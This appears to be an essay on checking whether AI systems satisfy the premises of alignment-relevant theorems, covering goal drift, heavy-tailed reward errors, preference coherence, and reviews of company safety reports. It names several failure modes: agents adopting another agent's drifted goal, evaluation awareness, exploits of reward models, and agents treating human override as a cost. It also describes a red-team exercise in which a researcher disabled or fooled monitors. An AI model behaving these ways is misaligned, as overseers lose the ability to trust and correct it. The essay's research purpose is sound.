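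To distinguish a higher-level rule from drift, the tester has to write down the rule in advance and find situations where the two predict different behavior. Three of Menon and colleagues' experiments create such situations. In the first, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) gave one goal and a user message gave the opposite one. In the second, the agent pursued one goal for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to give it the opposite goal. The third is the takeover from a drifting agent. The table shows what three simple rules predict and what three of the models did. The Gemini 2.5 Flash results are for the version without reasoning.

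| Rule or model | User contradicts system prompt | System prompt rewritten | Takeover from a drifting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: follow the latest instruction | User's goal | New goal | Assigned goal |
| Rule: follow the system prompt | System prompt's goal | New goal | Assigned goal |
| Rule: continue the pattern in the context | No prediction | Old goal | Drifted goal |
| GPT-5.1 | System prompt's goal | New goal | Assigned goal |
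| Gemini 2.5 Flash | User's goal | New goal | Drifted goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Usually the system prompt's goal | Old goal | Drifted goal |

GPT-5.1 behaved as if it had a stable rule of following the system prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked like a follower of the latest instruction in the first two experiments, but that rule doesn't explain why it adopted another agent's drift. Mistaking the stakeholders' emails for instructions wouldn't explain it either, because the model didn't drift when it received such emails during its own run. Qwen3-235B fits the rule of continuing the pattern, which is stable in a sense but makes its goal depend on whatever is in the context.

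Ten runs per experiment are too few to settle these classifications, and the results can depend on whether the model uses reasoning. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal after the researchers rewrote its system prompt, while with reasoning it usually switched. Menon and colleagues also saw explicit evaluation awareness in some transcripts, and suggest that a model that suspects it is being tested may follow the user's newest message to show that it can adapt.

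Other experiments could better show whether a model's goals have changed. If an agent is following instructions, its behaviour should change abruptly when an instruction arrives, change back when the user withdraws it, and depend little on context length. If its goals are drifting, the change should build up with the amount of contrary material and persist after that material stops. To test whether a writing task changes a model's preferences or only the views it expresses for its user, a tester could add a separate decision, such as where to send a real donation. If the writing changes with the context but the donation doesn't, the model is probably adapting its writing to its audience.

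Mixtures of rankings raise the same difficulty, since the context may determine which ranking a model uses. Such a model satisfies the fixed-goal premise only if the context selects rankings in a stable way. To test this, the tester has to predict which ranking the model will use in contexts that were not used to find the rankings.

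## What a test result does to the theorem

A theorem gives no evidence about a system that doesn't satisfy its premise, so refuting the premise doesn't refute the conclusion. The effect of a test result otherwise depends on the theorem.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes mistakes, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original "base" model, measured by KL divergence, in the hope that the mistakes stay small near the base model.

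Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this depends on how often the mistakes are enormous. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. When the heavy tail comes from the error and not from the true value, such a policy may be no better than the base model. The proof constructs these policies by raising the total probability of answers with rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, which adds about c or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × ln((c/t) / P(U > t)). The table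 shows this divergence for c = 10 and three kinds of reward.

| Threshold t | Share of answers moved above t | KL if P(U > t) = 1/t³ | KL if only one answer in a billion follows that rule and the rest are normal | KL if P(U > t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 0.36 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 10.0 |

With an exponential tail, which is light, the extra reward requires about 10 units of divergence however high the threshold. With the power law, the required divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises. This is true even when only one answer in a billion follows the power law, and a tester who scored a million answers would have a 99.9 percent chance of seeing none of those.

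The theorem has a second branch with the opposite conclusion. If the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit. A developer should therefore be able to determine which branch applies by measuring the tails.

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, a small 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

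Sampling rarely produces extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores very highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to generate it. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

This is good evidence that the heavy-tailed branch doesn't apply to those reward models, but it doesn't show that the other branch does, because that branch also requires independence. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate that condition, and they give an example of what can go wrong. Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution. Answers with true values between −1 and 1 get scores with a random error of standard deviation 2, and all other answers get exactly the right score. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at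 every true value, but a very high score almost always comes from an answer in the middle range with a large positive error. So as a developer selects for higher and higher scores, the average true value of the chosen answers levels off at 1 instead of rising without limit.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found a similar pattern in newer reward models. They used six of them to score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect answers often had more widely spread ones. If a developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the top score, a wide spread of wrong answers eventually wins. For normally distributed scores, this happens at around

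n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, the crossover comes at about 260 answers. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.2, it comes at about 270,000. So light tails alone don't protect a developer who optimises hard.

The result of a tail test also stops applying when the reward model or the source of the text changes, because the premise concerns the scores that one reward model gives to one base model's answers. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave to a small language model's work on competition mathematics. A normal curve fitted the top 20 percent of scores well in every example. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic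 Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to find token sequences that the same reward model would score highly. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards grew clearly heavier than a normal distribution's. As divergence increased, the reward kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

A tail can be heavier than normal without being heavy in the theorem's sense, as an exponential tail is. The theorem also concerns the base model's answers, not those of a policy trained to exploit the reward. But the attack shows that sampling ordinary answers hadn't revealed how the reward model scores answers optimized to exploit it.

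Other rewards are heavy-tailed by nature. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent rewarded with its profits, since financial returns have heavy tails. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but the agent would then have no incentive to avoid a loss bigger than the cap.

Tail measurements are also easy to get wrong. The usual summary is the tail index, which is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential ones and negative for distributions with an upper limit. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated it for the toxicity of text from four open models and met three false positives:

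- With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.
- Toxicity scores between 0 and 1 gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which suggests very heavy tails. On a log-odds scale, which has no upper limit, the indices fell to between −0.18 and 0.
- Two models seemed to differ when the tail meant the top 3 percent of scores, but not at other cut-offs.

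Reward scores have no fixed upper limit, so the second problem doesn't affect Kwa and colleagues' measurements, but the other two could. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which estimates an index for each prompt, describes the same difficulty with cut-offs, where a narrow tail makes the estimates noisy and a wide one makes them biased. Even a perfectly measured index of zero wouldn't show that the rewards are light-tailed, because the lognormal distribution has an index of zero and is heavy-tailed by the theorem's definition.

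### Gradient descent at the edge of stability

A premise can also fail while the conclusion still holds. Gradient descent reduces a network's loss L (its error on the training data) by repeatedly moving the parameters w a short way downhill, from w to w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size. Classical proofs that this works assume that the sharpness S of the loss surface, its curvature in the most curved direction, stays below 2/η.

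The one-dimensional loss ½Sx² shows why. Each gradient descent step multiplies x by 1 − ηS, where η is the step size and S is the sharpness. With a step size of 0.01, x shrinks only if S is below 200. At a sharpness of 190, the factor is −0.9, so x changes sign at each step and shrinks. At 210, the factor is −1.1, and x grows more than 100-fold in 50 steps.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) measured sharpness while training three kinds of network at a range of step sizes η. The sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered at that value or just above it. The loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling over long ones, although by the classical calculation training should have diverged.

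Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why, building on earlier work by Damian. The classical argument approximates the loss by a quadratic, which leaves out the way curvature itself changes from place to place. Suppose the parameters swing a distance x from their average position w̄ along the most curved direction u. With one more term in the approximation, the gradient is

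∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xS(w̄)u + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The middle term produces the swings and averages out because x keeps changing sign. The last term doesn't average out, because x² is never negative, so every step also moves the parameters towards lower sharpness. When sharpness passes 2/η, the swings grow, which pushes sharpness back down, and the swings then shrink.

The swings themselves are often chaotic, so Cohen and colleagues modelled the average path instead, with an equation they call a central flow:

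dw/dt = −η [ ∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w) ]

Here σ² is the average squared size of the swings. When one direction is at the limit and sharpness would otherwise keep rising, the central flow uses σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖², the only value that holds sharpness at exactly 2/η. In a vision transformer, this value closely matched the measured swings. The central flow also stayed close to the real path of training, while the standard approximation, which has no sharpness term, drifted away from it.

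The rebuilt theory has its own premises. Its derivation is informal and covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step, whereas developers train on random batches. Nobody has explained why sharpness rises. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) cites work on random batches and on the widely used optimiser Adam.

Measuring sharpness therefore showed that the classical proofs gave the wrong reason for the success of training. Alignment researchers can mistake a failed premise for reassurance. A model with incomplete preferences may still resist shutdown, because training could have produced that behaviour in some other way. Similarly, the agents that Richens and colleagues trained failed the regret premise completely but still had accurate world models.

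### Weights that can exist and weights that training finds

Some theorems establish only that a suitable network exists. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) constructs weights for a simplified attention layer that make it change its prediction for a new input exactly as one step of gradient descent on the input-output pairs in its prompt would change a linear model's prediction. If pretrained language models worked this way, theorists could apply decades of results on gradient descent to in-context learning.

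The construction proves that some weights behave like this, not that a language model has them. The paper also found strong evidence that training leads to the constructed weights, but only in networks trained on simple regression tasks. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes that a transformer can represent many algorithms, but that each needs particular parameter values, which training may not find.

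Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, first looked for signs of the construction in the weights of LLaMA-7B, an early open model trained on ordinary text. In a model that size, the construction would make more than 99.99 percent of the entries zero in the matrices that determine how strongly tokens attend to one another, but far fewer of LLaMA's entries were near zero. The construction's weights also include a factor of η/N, where N is the number of examples in the prompt, so they depend on that number, and the factor becomes infinite if there are no examples.

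The comparison of weights is weak evidence because a network can store the same information in rotated coordinates. Its matrices would then have few zeros even though it computed the same thing.

Shen and colleagues' behavioural tests are more informative. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA's predictions varied when the researchers reordered eight examples in its prompt. The predictions varied more than those of copies trained on the same examples one at a time, where order does matter. The researchers also fine-tuned copies of LLaMA on up to eight examples and compared them with the original model reading those examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned copies and the original agreed less about the ten most likely next words than the original agreed with itself when the examples were reordered.

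Order dependence rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, regardless of which part of the network is supposed to implement it. An approximate match is still possible, and Shen and colleagues set no tolerance for one. In other experiments, order dependence added only a few hundredths of a bit to a model's prediction loss. Shen and colleagues also couldn't try every subset of the parameters, so they tested the whole model and a few single layers. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis, which seems right. Their result doesn't affect the theorem about constructed weights, but the claim about pretrained models needs separate evidence.

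The heavy-tail theorem has the same limit, because it proves that harmful low-divergence policies exist but doesn't prove that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both reward and divergence, in which case the true value might also rise.

### Putting a measured violation into a theorem

An approximate theorem has the form "if the violation is at most ε, the conclusion holds to within f(ε)". A tester measures the violation and uses f to calculate how closely the conclusion still holds. The regret term in Richens and colleagues' world-model theorem works like this, because a larger regret gives a looser bound on the error in the recovered model.

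Coherent probabilities give a simple example. Andrews and Sarkar's measure ℓ is the smallest number such that a model's stated probabilities can be made coherent by changing each one by at most ℓ. If a bet pays between 0 and 1 depending on which of four ranges a share's return falls in, the value the model puts on the bet differs from a coherent agent's by at most 4ℓ. For the most coherent model they tested, the average ℓ was 0.0021, so the difference is at most 0.0084 and a theorem about coherent bettors would be nearly right about this bet. For the least coherent model, the average was 0.199, which gives a limit of about 0.8. That rules out very little, since the bet pays at most 1.

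Zhang and colleagues do the same for heavy tails. Their premise is that the chance of a reward more than x from the average is at most 2 × exp(−(x/K)^θ) for some scale K. The number θ describes the tail: 2 for a tail like the normal distribution's, 1 for an exponential tail, and less than 1 for heavier ones. They replace the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which grows faster when a policy makes a rare answer much more likely. If D is the Rényi divergence from the base model, the average reward can rise by at most

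C × ( (2(D + k))^(1/θ) + 2 )

where C measures the spread of the rewards, and k depends on θ and the type of Rényi divergence. If D + k came to 4 in every case, the limit would be about 5C for θ = 2, 10C for θ = 1 and 66C for θ = 0.5. A heavier tail weakens the guarantee but doesn't remove it, whereas with a KL penalty any heavy tail removes it entirely.

Power-law tails are heavier than this premise allows for any θ, so the theorem supports no conclusion when a test finds one. Even when the premise holds, the theorem only limits how far the reward model's score can rise. This prevents a policy from gaining unlimited false reward but doesn't improve its answers.

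Many theorems have no approximate version. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, a single preference cycle means that no utility function represents the agent's choices, and the theorem provides no measure of how well the best candidate fits. A tester who finds cycles in 1 percent of triples can't conclude that expected utility theory is 99 percent right about the model.

A nearly true premise doesn't guarantee a nearly true conclusion. A reward that follows a power law one time in a billion and a normal distribution otherwise is almost identical to a purely normal one, yet KL penalties offer protection only in the normal case. If no theorem covers approximate premises, the tester can try to prove one, change the system until the premise holds exactly, or test the conclusion directly.

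### Theorems about future systems

A failed check on a current model doesn't refute the forecast that much more capable models will satisfy a theorem's premises, but the theorem doesn't support that forecast either. Defenders of these theorems often rely on it when they reply that violations in current models don't matter because the theorems are about later systems. The most direct evidence for the forecast would be violations that shrink as models improve.

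Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences became more coherent as models got larger, but size had no clear effect in the value-ladder test of Ajayi and colleagues. In that test, turning on reasoning raised the score of each GPT-5.4 model more than moving from the smallest version to the full one did, though reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score.

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests, since a larger model could do better on Mazeika and colleagues' many easy comparisons just by making fewer careless mistakes. Because reasoning matters, the same weights can also fail a premise check in one setting and pass it in another, so a forecast has to specify how people will run the future system.

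A trend line describes the models and the test that produced it, and the data behind it usually fit several predictions about larger models. Suppose violations occur in 8, 4 and 2 percent of cases in three models, each ten times larger than the last, and each figure could be off by half a percentage point. If the rate keeps halving, it will fall below a tolerance of 0.1 percent after five more tenfold increases in size. But the same figures also fit a curve that levels off at 1 percent, above the tolerance. More data from small models won't distinguish the two curves, because they differ mainly at sizes nobody has tested.

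Large models may also work differently from small ones. Shen and colleagues describe a study by Akyürek and others in which small transformers learned regression in context by something like gradient descent, while larger ones behaved like the exact optimal solution. Anyone extrapolating from the small transformers would have expected better gradient descent. The researchers who proposed the original construction disagree, and claim that larger transformers still use gradient descent, with some extra transformations of the data.

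A trend also doesn't show what causes it. Larger models usually come with newer data and more training after pretraining, and developers can deliberately make a model satisfy a premise more or less closely. Yamin and colleagues trained small models to be substantially more coherent without making them larger.

The argument that future systems will satisfy a premise is more convincing for some premises than for others. Low regret on a wide range of tasks is close to what people mean by "capable", so a much more capable system would almost by definition come closer to the premise of the world-model theorem. But being capable in this sense does not require complete preferences, or a goal that stays the same in every context. For those premises, anyone making the argument has to say in advance how capable a system must be for the premise to hold, and within what tolerance, so that testers can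 check the forecast when such a system arrives.

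## Reporting a premise check alongside a theorem

Most people who read a theorem about AI systems in a research paper or a company's safety report can't rerun the tests behind it. They need a written account of what the theorem assumes, which of those assumptions someone has tested, and how much of the conclusion still holds given the results.

### Stating the premises

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, states premises unusually carefully. Clark argues that an agent that treats its goal as settled will count people's power to override it as a cost, because an override could stop it from achieving the goal. Clark lists four assumptions before starting the mathematics:

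- The agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous.
- They also satisfy the independence axiom, so the agent maximises expected utility.
- All costs and benefits are in units of the agent's own utility, so the argument can add and subtract them.
- Achievement of the goal has a fixed scale, from zero to a maximum.

Clark states that the argument doesn't cover agents with intransitive or incomplete preferences. One example is the agent Thornley proposes, which would be given incomplete preferences so that it won't resist shutdown.

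Clark also explains which results still hold if a simplifying assumption fails. Clark calculates thresholds for when the agent benefits from weakening people's power to override it. The thresholds are exact only if the agent's utility rises in proportion to how far it achieves its goal. Otherwise they are rough guides, but the chance of an override still lowers the agent's expected utility.

The paper's evidence that trained models meet the assumptions is weak. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common agents with settled goals are. The paper reports a pre-registered test, but it measures whether current systems can derive the argument from its premises. A model could pass without having complete preferences, just as an economist with muddled preferences can prove theorems about rational buyers.

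A full list of premises also shows how much is still untested. If a theorem has five independent premises and a tester is 90 percent confident in each, the chance that all five hold is 59 percent. An experiment that raises confidence in one premise to 99 percent increases that chance only to 65 percent, so a report on that experiment alone would make the theorem look much more likely to apply than it is.

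### A filled-in record

The record below covers the premise that a model's choices follow a single utility function. The numbers come from the value-ladder study by Ajayi and colleagues, in which models compared seven steadily better versions of an outcome with fixed statements on other topics. The record is for the model with the highest strict score among the 16 configurations they tested.

| Item | Entry |
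|---|---|
| Theorem | Von Neumann and Morgenstern: the agent maximises expected utility |
| Premise in words | One utility function explains the model's choices, apart from random errors |
| Premise in symbols | There is a function u such that the model tends to choose x over y exactly when u(x) > u(y) |
| Testable implication | If wᵢ is how often version i beats a fixed statement, then w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ w₇ |
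| Extra assumptions | The model itself values each version above the one before; its errors don't favour particular versions |
| Object and date | Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, temperature 0, tested in 2026 |
| Contexts | "A or B" questions: 100 ladders, each compared with 30 statements, giving 3,000 curves |
| Statistic | Share of curves that never fall |
| Null model | A perfect ranking with independent errors in 2.7 percent of answers, which passes 87 percent of the time; coin flips pass 6 percent |
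| Tolerance | A pass rate of at least 87 percent, chosen after seeing the result |
| Result | 80.1 percent (95 percent interval 77.3 to 82.9) |
| Premises not tested | Completeness, continuity, independence |
| What the theorem supports | No conclusion about expected utility. In these questions, the model chose about as consistently as a perfect ranker that errs in 4.4 percent of its answers |

The 2.7 percent error rate in the record is the average across all 16 configurations when they chose between two versions of the same outcome, so Claude's own rate may differ. Ajayi and colleagues set no exact tolerance, so the tolerance in the record comes from the null model.

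The 30 curves from one ladder share the same wording, so they aren't independent. The interval in the table also assumes a correlation of 0.1 between them, which makes the 3,000 curves equivalent to about 770 independent ones. If all the curves from a ladder passed or failed together, there would be only 100 independent results. The interval would then run from about 72 to 88 percent, which includes the tolerance, so the check would be inconclusive. If testers publish the result for each ladder, readers can calculate the correlation themselves.

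Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, and ranking descriptions may be easier for the model that wrote them. The record would be stronger with ladders by another author and with a positive control, such as a run in which the tester instructs the model to prefer the third version to the fourth.

### The same facts reported badly

The same study reports an average score of 91.8 percent for predicting held-out choices from a version's position on its ladder. A careless summary might read, "Language models choose as if they had a utility function, with 91.8 percent accuracy."

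Shuffling the positions still gave 66.4 percent, so knowing the position adds only about 25 points to reach 91.8 percent. A reader will probably assume it adds 42, by comparing 91.8 percent with the 50 percent that guessing would give. The summary also doesn't show the spread between models, whose strict scores ran from 10.1 to 80.1 percent.

The missing scope is the most serious problem because a reader could conclude that these models will act to bring about the outcomes they rank highly, and then apply a shutdown theorem to them. Zhou and Ackerman's models also had consistent rankings, but they wrote no better when a preferred outcome was at stake.

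Someone with the opposite bias could write that "only 59.5 percent of models' value curves are coherent". Readers would infer that models contradict themselves in two choices out of five, but a model with a perfect ranking that made errors in one answer out of ten would produce almost the same figure.

### What existing rules ask for

Machine learning conferences already require authors to disclose some information about a theorem's premises. The NeurIPS (2021) paper checklist asks whether authors stated the full set of assumptions and included complete proofs. Its guidance on limitations also asks them to discuss how robust their results are to violations of strong assumptions. A paragraph of discussion satisfies this guidance, so authors don't have to measure anything or name a system to which the theorem applies.

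ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences on language processing, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one. ACL's checklist covers ethics, societal impact and reproducibility. Reproducibility lets another team rerun a premise check, but it doesn't show that the check was well designed.

Preregistration fixes the choices that these checklists leave open, such as the tolerance and the null model. A dated plan would have set the 87 percent in the record above before anyone saw the 80.1. Preregistration protects less well in research on language models than in clinical trials, because a tester can run the whole experiment privately before registering it. If a tester tries 20 independent versions of a test, each with a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one wrongly passes is 64 percent. The record should therefore include the number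 of versions the tester ran, counting pilots.

Safety cases come closest to a full record. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and engineers in industries such as nuclear power have long written them. A good one lists its assumptions and the evidence that would defeat each claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of this structure. It presents the argument about misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour the developers didn't intend, as eight numbered claims followed by a list of limitations.

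The third claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports it with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained these models, and an alignment assessment. It rates each of these as showing only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger verdict depends on how independent they are. If the odds start at even and each line of evidence cuts them to a quarter, four independent lines leave a probability of about 0.4 percent. But if all four would miss a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, together they are worth little more than one line, and the probability is about 20 percent. Anthropic lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

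### What METR found the conclusions rested on

METR, a research organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Its reviews show how a reader can trace a conclusion back to its support.

Anthropic's February 2026 report assessed whether its models could automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the verdict was based mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, because the models had saturated most of the relevant tests. A saturated test can't distinguish a model just above its ceiling from one far above it. Staff opinion is a reasonable substitute when nothing better exists, but readers who saw only the verdict would assume it came from a measurement.

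In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of sabotage, but called several of the supporting claims weak. METR's confidence came partly from weeks of public use without a major incident. That record covers ordinary use well but is of little use for judging rare situations where sabotage would be advantageous. METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about evaluation awareness, which may have weakened the alignment assessment.

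The October review is the clearest example of agreement on a conclusion but not on the reasons for it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

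If the risk is low because capability is limited, the conclusion weakens with each more capable model. A reader told only that METR agreed with the conclusion would expect it to hold for as long as the safeguards do. A record of a premise check can mislead readers in the same way if it gives a verdict without naming the premise that the verdict depends on most.

Jurkovic and colleagues also reported that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

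METR has tested one supporting claim directly. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and who disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered his or her notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade monitoring. That conclusion depends on the premise that a model planning sabotage would have to write its plans down where a monitor can read them.

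### Whether every applied theorem needs a measurement

Researchers agree that a paper should state its theorem's assumptions, but disagree about whether someone must also test whether they hold. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines say that a theory paper "shouldn't be penalized for lacking experiments" and that reviewers should weigh its assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature. This keeps reviewers from demanding pointless experiments for useful mathematics. But if most papers in a field assume optimal policies, another paper that does so meets the norm, even if no trained model is close to optimal.

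The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of unrealistic assumptions in a 1953 essay, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that scientists should judge a theory by its predictions. For example, a theory that assumes an expert billiards player solves the equations for the ball's path will predict his shots well, even though he doesn't solve them. The argument suits theorems about training, where anyone can check whether the loss falls, but it suits shutdown theorems badly because people use them to predict the behaviour of systems that don't exist yet. The premises are often the only part of a shutdown theorem that anyone can test before those systems are built.

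Other philosophers of science ask what an idealisation does in the argument. Michael Weisberg distinguishes simplifications that scientists intend to remove later from those they keep because they isolate the causes that matter. Nancy Cartwright objects that many economic models need extra assumptions just to make a result provable, and that the result may then depend on them. Krakovna and Kramar's proof, for example, assumes that the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. This is a claim about the world that needs evidence, unless the conclusion also holds without it, in which case it is a harmless convenience. Theorists can sometimes settle such questions without an experiment, as Turner and Tadepalli did when they dropped the requirement of optimality.

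Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a strong case for more measurement, though she writes about companies' safety claims and not about theorems. She argues that these claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Applying a theorem to a named model without evidence about whether the model satisfies the theorem's premises has the same fault. Cotra wants outside investigators to turn questions about risk into testable hypotheses and publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

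Cotra also gives some support to the other side. She thinks that talk of verification and auditing is premature, since no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the models to game them. Requiring a measurement for every theorem could make this worse, because researchers would choose the easiest test that satisfied the rule. Small experiments rarely detect a violation, so requiring checks without a tolerance would produce many reports of "no significant violation" that taught the field very little.

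It is better to make whoever applies the theorem to a particular system responsible for reporting the premise check. A mathematician who proves a result about optimal agents needs only to state its assumptions. A company or campaigner who uses that proof to argue that a named model is safe, or dangerous, should supply the record of which premises were tested and what was found. "Not tested" should be an acceptable entry, because it is more informative than the result of an experiment too small to detect a violation.

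Developers have the best access to their models but also a stake in the result, while outsiders depend on whatever access they are given. Publishing the evidence partly solves this, because anyone can then redo the analysis. Cotra concedes that full transparency is impractical, and that METR published the methods but not the prompts or code behind one of its own investigations. Prompts matter more than usual in a premise check, because rewording them can be enough to change the result.

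### When a result expires

A premise check covers only the version of the system that the tester examined. Yamin and colleagues showed that new training can make a model more coherent. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a code tool made its poor posterior nearly exact, and turning on reasoning more than doubled GPT-5.4 Nano's score on the value ladders. Both passes and failures can therefore become outdated, and a theorem that didn't apply to last year's model may apply to this year's.

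METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and argued that its verdict also applied to future models within a specified scope. This is reasonable if the scope is defined by something measurable that the argument depends on. For instance, a verdict that rests on limited capability might cover any model that scores below a stated level on a stated test, but it shouldn't cover a model merely because it has a similar name or training method. Even a measurable scope can fail if capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, a possibility that Anthropic's August report lists.

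The date of an assessment also matters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5 and concerned the models that Anthropic had 113 days earlier, on July 15. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR's June report calls periodic assessment of a whole company more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. Periodic assessment would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

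A tester can make a record easier to renew by keeping a small set of questions to rerun. Suppose a model violated a premise in 2 percent of the original questions. The tester reruns 300 of them after every update and repeats the full check if 12 or more show a violation. If the violation rate is still 2 percent, this raises a false alarm about 2 percent of the time, and if the rate has risen to 6 percent, it detects the increase about 95 percent of the time. The questions have to stay out of the training data, and the rerun should use the same tools and standing instructions as the deployed system. A new tool or a much longer task creates situations that the old questions didn't cover, so it calls for a new check even when the rerun stays below 12 violations.
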